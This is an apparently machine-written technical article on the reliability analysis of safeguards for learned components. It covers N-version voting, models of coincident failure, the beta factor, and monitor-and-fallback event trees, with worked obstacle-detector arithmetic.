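# Reliability analysis of architectural safeguards in AI-enabled software systems

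## Learned components, safeguards and reliability terms

An AI-enabled system is software in which at least one part, called a learned component, got its behaviour from training on data, while the rest is ordinary program code. The learned component may be a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, or a language model that interprets a user's request. Learned components make mistakes, and no known training method removes them all. Designers therefore often arrange the rest of the system to tolerate them, for example by combining the outputs of several models by majority vote, checking a model's inputs or outputs, or switching to a simpler component. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) calls such arrangements architectural safeguards. Reliability analysis tries to quantify how much they help by estimating how often the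 whole system will fail, given how often the learned component does.

### Why learned components resist the usual analysis

Reliability engineering developed around hardware. Pumps and relays wear out, so an engineer can run a batch until some break and calculate a failure rate from the count. Software does not degrade that way, as Melliar-Smith noted in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (1983), a report for NASA. A software fault is present from the day someone introduces it, but it causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. If exactly the same circumstances recur, the program fails again.

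In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why probability applies to software failures even though the randomness comes from the world and not from the program. The demand space is every situation that a program could ever have to handle, and the failure set is the situations within it that the program gets wrong. The failure set stays the same until someone changes the program, but nobody can predict which demand will come next, so nobody can predict whether it will be in the failure set.

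The set of inputs on which a component fails is much harder to map for a learned component than for hand-written code. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by aerospace, railway and automotive engineers, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the fact that data determine what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what a classical program does. Developers train a pedestrian detector, for example, because they cannot write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a pedestrian. Reviewers therefore have no complete specification to check the component against, and even deciding whether a particular output was a failure may take human judgement.

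Learned components can also fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly. Scheerer cites experiments by Tian and colleagues, who took images that networks had classified correctly and artificially changed the brightness or added harsh weather. These changes could drastically alter the classification.

When a learned component gives a wrong answer, nothing at run time flags the error. A program that divides by zero stops with an error message, but a detector that misses a truck returns the same empty list it would return for an empty road. The network's confidence score is not a reliable warning, because networks sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence.

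The outputs of learned components depend on the training data and the operating conditions, as Schuler explains in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, and those conditions change. A detector trained on summer images may get worse in December even if nobody has changed it, so a failure rate measured in July may no longer hold.

### Failure on demand, failure per hour

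In a car with automatic emergency braking, a learned component, the obstacle detector, reads camera images and reports whether something blocks the road. A demand is an occasion when something does block the road and the car has to brake. In this example, the detector misses 1 demand in 100, a figure invented for easy arithmetic. Braking on an empty road is a different failure and must be counted separately.

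The detector's probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then 0.01. In the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the demands in the failure set:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x \in \text{failure set}} P(x)$$

The software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor reportedly had a required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, though the British regulator eventually accepted 0.001. The imaginary detector's pfd is ten times the accepted figure.

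The distribution $P$ in the formula is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input and condition occurs in use. If nine in ten demands occur by day, when the detector misses 0.5% of obstacles, and one in ten by night, when it misses 5.5%, its pfd is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01, as before. If the car is then sold to a taxi firm that meets half its demands at night, the pfd triples to 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.055 = 0.03, even though the detector is unchanged. A pfd is therefore meaningful only for a given profile.

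For systems that work continuously, engineers prefer a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Civil flight control software falls under a requirement that people usually translate as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The two measures convert into each other if one knows how often demands arise. If the car meets one demand in every 50 hours of driving, the detector's failure rate is 0.01 / 50 = 0.0002 per hour. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* lecture gives the most common formula for the chance of getting through $t$ hours without a failure when the rate $\lambda$ is constant:

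$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Over 1,000 hours, the reliability is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. This assumes a constant failure rate, an assumption that easily fails for a learned component because a week of fog is enough to change the rate.

### The safeguard patterns

The simplest safeguard is an input filter, which checks each input before it reaches the learned component. If the input resembles the training data, the filter passes it on; otherwise, the system enters a fail-safe mode. Scheerer describes a version by Shafaei and colleagues for automated driving. The filter does not check the component's output, so it cannot catch an error on an ordinary image.

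An N-version system safeguards a component by running several versions of it and comparing their outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the classic form, in which N differently built programs run in parallel on the same input. A voter collects their outputs and, when they differ, takes the majority to be right. If the outputs are numbers, such as steering angles, the voter can average them. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes applying this idea to learned components, with the voter in a separate software module. The models would have different architectures, or share one architecture but have different training data or starting values.

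The versions must differ for voting to protect against design faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the field's standard glossary, explains that identical copies protect well against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently. They don't protect against a design fault that the same input always triggers, because every copy contains it. *GURU* (2026) reports that, in operating experience with digital instrumentation in nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant common-cause concern. Different versions can still fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure, and how much voting improves reliability depends on how often this happens.

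A recovery block runs its versions one after another instead. Melliar-Smith gives the steps:

1. The system keeps what it needs to restore its present state, and runs the first version.
2. An acceptance test checks the result. If it passes, the program carries on.
3. If the result fails the test, or the version crashes or runs out of time, the system restores the old state and runs the next version.
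4. If no version passes, the whole block reports failure to the part of the program that called it.

His example is a sorting program. The acceptance test checks that the items are in order and that their sum has not changed. This takes less computation than checking that they are the same items, but it is a weaker test, since a faulty version that turned the list 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass. A voter needs no such test because it only compares results. Avižienis pointed out that an acceptance test has to be specific to each service. This is a serious problem for an obstacle detector, because no quick test shows whether "road clear" is true. A car also cannot restore its earlier state once it has driven on.

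Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, observes that in control systems it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but still possible to tell whether the system will remain in a condition from which a simpler component could recover it. Sha's Simplex architecture relies on this second check. It has a capable but unverified primary controller, a simple and verified fallback, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor lets the primary's command through unless the command might take the system out of the region where the fallback can keep it stable. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

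When the primary is a neural network, the monitor can check more signals. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use it to check the machine's state, and note that it could also read the network's output or internal activations. The monitor returns control to the network when conditions are safe again. However, repeatedly switching between two controllers that are each stable may produce unstable behaviour, and delays between components leave less time for the fallback to act. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception instead of control, and the obstacle detector is a perception component. Its fallback might be a simple distance check that brakes for any solid object the radar detects within stopping distance. This check is crude and would probably also brake for a steel plate lying in the road.

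The idea also works outside vehicles. Online services that rely on a model can keep a second one in reserve. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) points out that if one group of input data breaks, a fallback model that never used that group keeps its accuracy.

The faults a safeguard protects against depend partly on the hardware it runs on. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) consider a "doer" with a "checker", which are other names for a primary and a monitor. A checker on a separate processor core covers random hardware faults in the doer's core, while one on the same core covers only systematic faults, which come from the design.

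Finally, the fallback can be a human operator, who takes over when the component reports low confidence and the system rejects its output. In a reliability calculation, the operator is another component with a probability of failure and a reaction time. The time available to react ranges from hours for an operator reviewing loan decisions to perhaps a second or two for a driver whose car has just failed to detect a truck.

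### How good is the monitor, and what happens after the alarm?

A monitor's detection coverage is the share of the primary's failures that it catches in time. Its false alarm rate is the share of the primary's correct outputs that it rejects. In 10,000 demands, the obstacle detector misses 100 times. A monitor that catches 90 of these misses has a coverage of 0.9. If it also rejects 198 of the 9,900 correct detections, its false alarm rate is 0.02. Even at these rates, 198 of the monitor's 288 alarms, more than two in three, are false.

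An alarm counts only if it comes in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a correct alarm with only 20 metres left comes too late to count.

The right response to an alarm depends on which property the system most needs. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. These properties can conflict, although people often treat them as the same. For example, a car that never leaves the garage is very safe but never available, while a car that is available every day may still miss one obstacle a year and hit it.

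A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Systems usually achieve this by stopping, which a train can do safely and a car usually can. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely and must continue to operate, perhaps with reduced performance, so its fallback must be able to fly. The architecture reflects whether a system stops or continues after a failure. In the catalogue of Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, a 2-of-2 pair runs only while both channels agree. It fails safely if stopping is safe, but it stops more often than either channel would alone. Three versions with a majority vote can continue after one fails.

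### Three tools for the calculations

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as "the car hits the obstacle", and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could cause it. If those failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when the failures are rare, roughly add at an OR gate.

A Markov chain lists the states a system can be in, such as "detector in charge", "fallback in charge" and "stopped", and gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in a single step. The next state depends only on the current one, which makes it practical to calculate the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

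A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show direct dependencies between them. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities. The network can represent two components that tend to fail together, for example with arrows from "fog" to both "camera misses" and "laser scanner misses". Scheerer describes a method by Serban, Poll and Visser that generates such a network from a software architecture annotated with the uncertainty of its parts.

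### Kinds of evidence

Figures for a safeguard's effect come from seven kinds of evidence. Each kind needs to be assessed for what its figures do and do not prove about the real system.

- Probability theory yields formulas for voting and monitoring. Do real components fail as independently as the formulas suppose?
- Architecture models, such as those of the Palladio prediction method, give a figure before anyone has built the system. Where did the input probabilities come from?
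- Model checking computes probabilities over every state of a model of the system and its environment. How closely does that model resemble the real environment?
- Controlled experiments count failures with and without the safeguard. Are the test inputs anything like the operational profile?
- Statistical testing runs the finished system on a sample of realistic demands. How many demands without a failure does a given claim need?
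- Field experience covers the real profile, by definition. Who counted the failures, and would the system have done as well without the safeguard?
- Standards bodies and assurance specialists judge all the rest. How much weight do they let a calculated number carry when someone has to decide whether the system may go into service?

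## Probability models of redundant components

Suppose the car carries three obstacle detectors instead of one, and a voter applies the brakes when at least two of them report an obstacle. Each has the same pfd as before, $p = 0.01$. The vote fails if exactly two detectors miss the obstacle, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If the detectors fail independently, the probabilities multiply and the system's pfd is

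$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.0003, or one missed obstacle in roughly 3,400 demands. Five detectors with a majority vote would miss about one in 100,000. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, the chance of a majority failure falls exponentially with the number of versions, provided that the versions fail independently and seldom. (If $p$ is above 0.5, the majority is usually wrong and voting makes matters worse.)

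If detectors failed completely independently, an engineer could build a system as reliable as desired by combining enough mediocre ones. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls such results "little more than mathematical curiosities" because complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs.

### Hard inputs and the Eckhardt–Lee model

When one detector misses an obstacle, there is reason to expect the next to have trouble too, because the cause may be fog or a dark coat against a dark hedge, which could affect both. If detectors failed independently, a miss by one would carry no information about the next. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed the dependence between failures as a formula.

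Their model randomly draws a demand $x$ from the operational profile and a version from the population of all versions the development process could have produced. For hand-written software, that population is every program a team might have written from the specification. For a neural network, it would be every network the same training recipe could produce from different random starting values. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the share of this population that fails on $x$, and its average over the profile is $p$, the pfd of a randomly chosen version.

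Now let two teams produce a version each, with no contact between them. On a given demand $x$, both versions fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average over the profile is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

Because a variance is never negative, an average pair fails with probability at least $p^2$, and with exactly $p^2$ only if every demand is equally difficult. Keeping the teams further apart cannot lower this probability, since the derivation already assumes they are perfectly isolated. Eckhardt and Lee give an analogy with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25.

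For the obstacle detectors the gap can be much wider. Suppose that 5% of demands are hard, that each version fails on 20% of those, and that none fails elsewhere. The average pfd is still 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. But two versions miss the same obstacle on 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 of demands, twenty times the 0.0001 that independence gives. For three detectors and a voter, the voting formula holds at each level of difficulty, and averaging over the levels gives

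$$0.05 \times (3 \times 0.2^2 - 2 \times 0.2^3) = 0.0052$$

Voting roughly halves the failure probability, but would cut it by a factor of more than thirty if the components failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses the term "redundancy effectiveness" for the actual reduction as a share of the reduction expected under independence. Here it is (0.01 − 0.0052) / (0.01 − 0.0003), or 49%.

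The same average pfd of 0.01 is compatible with very different results, depending on how the difficulty is spread:

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard demand | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.0052 | 0.0029 |
| 1.67% | 60% | 0.006 | 0.0108 | 0.0114 |
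| 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When 60% of versions fail on each hard demand, three detectors with a voter are worse than one detector on those demands, and five are worse still, because a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case with the same 60% and thought it "perhaps highly unlikely". They also proved that voting improves on a single version on average if no demand makes more than half the versions in the population fail. That condition may be safe to assume for hand-written programs, but it looks less safe for networks that share a training set, because if the set contains no overturned lorries, most of the networks may well miss one.

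Demands on which more than half the population of versions fails also limit how much redundancy can help. As the number of versions grows, the system comes to fail on all of these demands, and adding more versions does not prevent those failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they invented some. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. The average pfd is 0.0002. Using five versions then reduces the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than five orders of magnitude. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. These numbers illustrate how sensitive the result is to the independence assumption, but they are not estimates for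 any system.

These results are averages over the population of versions, and a particular set of versions may do much better or worse. Two versions can, by chance, never fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, some voting triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Versions made by different methods

If versions from one process find the same demands hard, the obvious remedy is to use two processes. Littlewood and Miller worked out the consequences in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and a pair with one version from each fails together with probability

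$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose again that 5% of demands are hard for each method, and that its versions fail on those 20% of the time. If the two sets of hard demands are the same, the pair fails on 0.002 of demands, as before. If half of A's hard demands are also hard for B, the pair fails on 0.001 of demands. If the sets do not overlap, the pair never fails together, which is better than if failures were independent.

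The pair matches the independent figure of 0.0001 only when one in twenty of network A's hard demands is also hard for network B, the overlap expected by chance. The covariance is negative only if B performs better than its own average on the demands where A does badly. A camera network and a radar network might achieve this in fog, which degrades the camera's image much more than the radar's signal, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is probably hard for both to detect. Two camera networks with different layer structures but the same training images differ less from each other than a camera network and a radar network do.

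Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, list three properties that design choices should have to reduce common failures under the Littlewood–Miller model. The choices must be logically unrelated, the common failures of versions that share one choice must have different causes from those of versions that share another, and no method may be superior to the others. They add that in a neural network such choices emerge from the architecture, the data and the optimisation, and the human designers do not make them explicitly. A manager can tell one team to use a different algorithm, but cannot ensure that a network relies on outlines instead of textures.

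The formula permits a negative covariance but does not guarantee one, because two difficulty functions can differ greatly and still rise and fall together. It therefore does not support another claim by Rosales and colleagues, that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues consider a positive covariance likely and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative one in a real application. They have the same doubt about channels that use different sensors, because such sensors protect against each other's physical failures but the processing behind them may still have the same design faults.

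Using two methods still has a modest guaranteed benefit. Because $2\theta_A\theta_B \le \theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2$ on every demand, a mixed pair fails together no more often than AA and BB pairs do on average. However, a mixed pair can be worse than the best single-method pair. For example, if B's versions fail on 30% of A's hard demands, an AB pair fails on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003 of demands, compared with 0.002 for an AA pair.

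Majority voting among different networks can also fail more often than voting among identical copies, as Littlewood and colleagues mention. Suppose snow, glare and tunnel exits each occur in 0.5% of demands and never overlap. The first network always fails in snow and glare, the second in glare and tunnel exits, and the third in tunnel exits and snow, so each has a pfd of 0.01. Each condition makes two of the three networks fail, so the vote fails on 1.5% of demands, whereas three copies of any one network would fail on 1%.

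### The beta factor

Engineers who work with redundant pumps and valves face the same problem and often handle it with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channels. Mud on a lens that feeds all three networks is such a cause. The remaining failures count as independent, so for three channels and a majority vote

$$P \approx \beta p + 3[(1-\beta)p]^2 - 2[(1-\beta)p]^3$$

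With $p = 0.01$ and β = 0.1, the system's pfd is 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012. Increasing the number of channels to five removes nearly all of the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The system's pfd therefore cannot fall below βp, here 0.001, however many channels it has.

Littlewood reports hardware data from Bourne and colleagues (1981) in which β lies between 0.07 and 0.4. In their example, a system of three components with majority voting must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could have a failure probability of 0.018 if the components failed independently, but with realistic common causes it must be below about 0.005.

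IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, obtains β from a questionnaire. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, reports that it has 37 questions on eight kinds of defence against common causes, and that the answers add up to a score that determines β. The score rates engineering practices and is not based on a count of coincident failures in the system at hand. Inferring from it how far the errors of two neural networks overlap would be a considerable leap.

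β is not necessarily constant either. Littlewood points out that work on the individual channels may remove the failures they do not share but leave the common ones. If better training cut the detectors' pfd from 0.01 to 0.005 in this way, β would double from 0.1 to 0.2 and the floor would stay at 0.001. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

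A value of β that fits one arrangement can also be badly wrong for another. In the example with 5% hard demands, two versions fail together on 0.002 of demands, and a β of about 0.19 reproduces that figure. With the same β, the formula for three channels gives 0.0021, less than half of the true 0.0052. In the beta model, a shared cause disables all three channels at once, whereas a hard input may cause any two to fail while the third still works. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a configuration factor that partly corrects this error by adjusting β to the voting arrangement.

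### Models for N-version machine learning

Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba has worked out formulas for learned components that treat each one as a black box. In *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, Machida (2019) distinguishes two ways to make errors differ. The system can run different models or give a model different inputs about the same scene, such as images from two cameras.

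Each kind of diversity has a parameter. For model diversity, α is the overlap between the failure sets of two models, as a share of the smaller set. For input diversity, the parameter is the probability that a model fails on the second image given that it failed on the first. Machida writes β for it, but the letter $c$ avoids confusion with the beta factor. If the models have failure probabilities $f_1 \le f_2$, the probability that both outputs are wrong is:

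- $\alpha f_1$ for two models on one image
- $c f_1$ for one model on two images
- $\left[c\,\alpha + (1-c)\,\dfrac{f_2 - \alpha f_1}{1 - f_1}\right] f_1$ for two models with an image each

With $f_1 = f_2 = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.4$, the results are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.00085. Combining the two kinds of diversity does best here, and in a summary of Machida's later work the University of Tsukuba calls the combination the most stable method under generally assumed conditions. However, it is not always best. In Machida's numerical example, two poor models each fail on 20% of inputs, again with $c = 0.4$. If their failure sets do not overlap, the models can never both fail on the same image, but two different images can each fall into the failure set of the model that receives it. The formula gives a 3% probability of this, and a shared image remains better until $\alpha$ reaches 0.2.

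These formulas rely on some generous assumptions. They count the system as failed only when both outputs are wrong, which assumes that the system can pick the right output when the two disagree. An obstacle detector can brake if either model reports an obstacle, although this causes more false braking. A sign reader has no such rule when one model outputs "stop" and the other outputs "60". The formula for two models and two images also treats the second image as an ordinary one if it lies outside the first model's failure set. But if fog caused the first miss, the second camera is in the same fog, so the true figure is probably higher than 0.00085. Machida also measures $f$ by the number of inputs in the failure set, which matches the pfd only if all inputs are equally frequent.

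With three models and a majority vote, the relevant comparison is with the best of the three. If $P_{12}$ is the chance that models 1 and 2 both fail, and so on, the vote fails with probability

$$P_{12} + P_{13} + P_{23} - 2P_{123}$$

Suppose three models detect obstacles by majority vote. The best model misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the two weaker ones each miss 1 in 100 and share a fifth of their misses. Both weaker models then miss the same 2 obstacles in 1,000, so the vote misses these obstacles even when the best model detects them. The system therefore misses at least twice as many obstacles as the best model would alone. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, similarly concluded from image classifiers that a majority vote of three models does not always beat the best one.

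*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses two quantities to separate the choice of voter from the choice of models. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one model is right, and certainty is the share in which all are. No voter can recover an answer that no model gave, and a sensible voter never discards a unanimous correct one, so reliability lies between certainty and coverage. For three detectors in the example with 5% hard demands, the limits are 0.9756 and 0.9996, and the majority vote achieves 0.9948. Braking whenever any one detector reports an obstacle would reach the upper limit for missed obstacles, but again with more false braking.

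Machida and co-authors have also used Petri nets to model systems whose components develop faults during operation and are periodically restored. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, here "healthy", "faulty" and "under restoration", at random or at fixed times. To illustrate the benefit of periodic restoration, suppose a fault corrupts a model once in 1,000 hours on average and the system reloads a clean copy every 10 hours. A corrupted model then stays in service for about 5 hours on average, so the model is corrupted about 0.5% of the time. The system has one fewer voter during each reload, so restoring too often can also reduce reliability. Reloading removes faults that a model acquires in service, such as corrupted memory or weights that an attacker has altered, but not errors from training, which the clean copy also contains.

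### When the voter fails

Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter. A real voter fails with some probability $v$, and because every output passes through it, the system's pfd is approximately $v$ plus the probability that a majority of the versions fail. With $v = 0.001$, the independent triple's pfd rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and most of its failures come from the voter. The pfd of the triple with hard demands rises from 0.0052 to 0.0062. A voter that failed on 0.5% of demands would cancel the benefit of that triple over a single detector.

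Comparing two yes-or-no signals takes very little code, and a failure probability far below 0.001 is plausible for that code. Outputs from object detectors are harder to compare because they are boxes around objects, and the voter must first decide which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida describe a common method, which divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover and groups boxes whose ratio is high enough. If the threshold is badly chosen, the voter can treat three correct detections of one pedestrian as separate objects with one vote each, and a majority rule then discards all three. *Diversity and Adjudication* (2015) warns that complex ways of combining outputs can defeat the purpose of diversity by adding their own risk.

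### Where the variance would come from

None of these models predicts the size of its dependence term. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence must be measured, so two versions with a pfd of 0.001 each do not justify a claim of 0.000001 for the pair, even if that claim would reduce testing. Estimating $\theta(x)$ directly would require many independently developed programs for the same task, but a real project has two or three.

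The variance is easier to estimate for learned components because a developer can train a small network fifty times and count how many of the resulting networks fail on each image in a labelled test set. Repeating this with a second training recipe gives an estimate of the covariance. These estimates apply to road use only if hard images are as common in the test set as hard demands are in traffic. *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System*, by Machida, states in its abstract that in practice neither the models' failure sets nor the distribution of their inputs can be obtained, and calls this a fundamental barrier. Repeated training is also infeasible for a model that costs millions to train.

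Testing each detector separately cannot show how often a majority of three fails. Each detector would have a measured pfd of 0.01 in every row of the table above, whether the majority fails on 0.0003 of demands or on 0.0108.

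## Probability models of monitors and fallback

Adding detectors does little to catch the obstacles that most detectors miss. With a monitor and a fallback, by contrast, the fallback handles only the demands that the monitor passes to it. Suppose the car keeps a single obstacle detector, with its pfd of 0.01. A monitor checks each of the detector's answers, and when the monitor rejects one, a simple radar check determines whether the car brakes.

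### The event tree

An event tree starts from one event, here a demand, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The detector is right or wrong, the monitor raises an alarm or stays silent, and after an alarm the fallback succeeds or fails. The probability of each path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it.

The detector has pfd $p$, and the monitor has detection coverage $c$ and false alarm rate $f$. The fallback needs two failure probabilities, $r_1$ after a true alarm and $r_0$ after a false one, because it faces different demands in the two cases. Three branches end in a failure of the system, and their probabilities add:

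$$P(\text{fail}) = p(1-c) + p\,c\,r_1 + (1-p)\,f\,r_0$$

With $c = 0.9$, $f = 0.02$ and both fallback probabilities at 0.05, 10,000 demands divide as follows:

| Branch | Demands | System failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses, monitor silent | 10 | 10 |
| Detector misses, monitor raises alarm | 90 | 4.5 |
| Detector right, monitor raises false alarm | 198 | 9.9 |
| Detector right, monitor silent | 9,702 | 0 |

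The system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.00244, about a quarter of the detector's. In two-fifths of the system's failures, the detector had found the obstacle, but the monitor rejected its correct output and the radar check then missed the obstacle.

The formula does not assume independence and holds exactly for any system with this structure. Dependence enters through the values of $c$ and $r_1$, which both describe demands on which the detector has failed. If the fallback shares a sensor with the detector, the same sensor problem may make both fail. If this raises $r_1$ to 0.5 while $r_0$ stays at 0.05, the system's pfd becomes 0.001 + 0.0045 + 0.00099 = 0.0065, and most of the monitor's benefit is lost. An engineer who tested the fallback only on ordinary demands would miss this problem because the measured failure probability would still be about 0.05.

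With a better detector, the monitor can make the system less reliable. If $p$ falls to 0.001 and nothing else changes from the first case, the pfd is 0.0001 + 0.000045 + 0.000999 = 0.00114, compared with 0.001 for the detector alone. The monitor still prevents most of the detector's misses from becoming system failures, but it also sends nearly 2% of all demands to the fallback when the detector was right. The fallback fails fifty times as often as the detector.

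A monitor therefore reduces the failure probability only if

$$p\,c\,(1-r_1) > (1-p)\,f\,r_0$$

The left side is the failures that the monitor and fallback together prevent, and the right side is the failures they cause. With the first case's values, the monitor no longer reduces failures overall if the detector's pfd is below about 0.00117. At $p = 0.01$, the monitor could reject up to 17% of correct answers and still reduce failures overall, but at $p = 0.001$ the limit is 1.7%.

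The monitor's coverage $c$ also limits its benefit. Even with a perfect fallback and no false alarms, the system fails on $p(1-c)$ of demands, so a monitor that catches 90% of failures can reduce the failure probability at most tenfold.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

A monitor's coverage is defined for the failures of one particular primary, so changing the primary can change the coverage even if the monitor stays the same. Engineers sometimes treat coverage as a property of the monitor alone.

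Suppose the monitor uses only the input images and raises an alarm for fog. Of the detector's 100 misses in 10,000 demands, 90 happen in fog, which gives the coverage of 0.9. After the developers train the detector on more fog images, it misses only 10 obstacles in fog and the same 10 elsewhere, so its pfd falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The monitor still raises the same 288 alarms, but only 10 of them are now true, so coverage drops to 0.5 and the false alarm rate rises to 0.028.

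The system's pfd has not moved at all. It is still 0.0024, because the fallback was already handling every foggy demand, and the retraining improved the detector only where nobody was listening to it. The car would now do better without the monitor. (In one simulation, training the primary even weakened the monitor itself.)

Coverage can be close to zero for an entire class of failures. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes guards for self-driving cars that check each planned manoeuvre against a model of the surroundings, which lists the objects detected nearby. If the guard uses the same model as the primary system and perception has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian. The guard may still have excellent coverage of planning errors, so a single coverage figure for both kinds of error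 depends mostly on how common each kind is.

Giving the guard its own perception system restores some coverage but reintroduces the problem of common failures. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the two systems would fail independently, though they think testing could support modest confidence and reveal signs of dependence.

Another approach is to bound the risk regardless of what the primary does. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) does this by redefining monitor failure. At each step, the monitor has a set of actions it would accept. It has failed if that set contains any action from which the system could not stay safe, even if the primary never proposes that action. The resulting probability does not depend on the primary's behavior, so it remains valid after the primary is retrained. However, the bound is pessimistic because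 it counts monitor errors on unsafe actions that no actual primary would propose. It also depends on a design-time certificate for the fallback, which has its own residual probability of being invalid.

### An alarm has a deadline

Because late alarms do not count, detection coverage depends partly on how fast the rest of the system responds and how fast the car is moving. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 45 metres, the car can travel another 20 metres, or one second, before it must brake. The fallback needs 0.3 seconds to decide and apply the brakes, which leaves the monitor 0.7 seconds to raise the alarm.

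Suppose that at 20 metres per second the monitor eventually notices 96% of the detector's misses, and notices 15 out of 16 of those quickly enough. Its coverage is 0.96 × 15/16 = 0.9. At 25 metres per second, the car needs 39 metres to stop and must brake within about 0.24 seconds. The fallback alone takes longer than that, so coverage falls to zero even though the monitor and detector are unchanged.

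A monitor that reads ten images a second can reduce false alarms by waiting for five suspicious images in a row. This filters out most momentary glitches but takes half a second. Waiting for eight would take 0.8 seconds, which is already too late at the lower speed.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) states the same constraint for Simplex designs in mobile networks, where a learned policy controls radio equipment. After the system leaves the region where the monitor allows the primary to run, it keeps moving until the fallback has taken over. The fallback must be able to recover from the furthest state the system could reach in that time. The delay includes the age of the monitor's information, because a monitor that needs several measurements to work out the state can determine only what the state was at the first of them. Tuning the monitor for fewer false alarms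 moves the trigger outwards, which leaves less margin for this delay.

Al-Eryani also describes a model by Kaczmarek (2026) that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a measured miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of delays, and uses these to derive a bound on the risk of failure over a finite period. The model resembles an event tree with timing added. It requires errors to occur at stable rates, and Al-Eryani points out that an adversary who can manipulate the monitor's measurements does not cause errors at a stable rate.

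### Drift

Some monitors cannot detect whether a single answer is wrong but can detect that answers have become worse. They count failures over many tasks and withdraw the primary when the count gets too high. Some failures must therefore happen before such a monitor can detect a decline.

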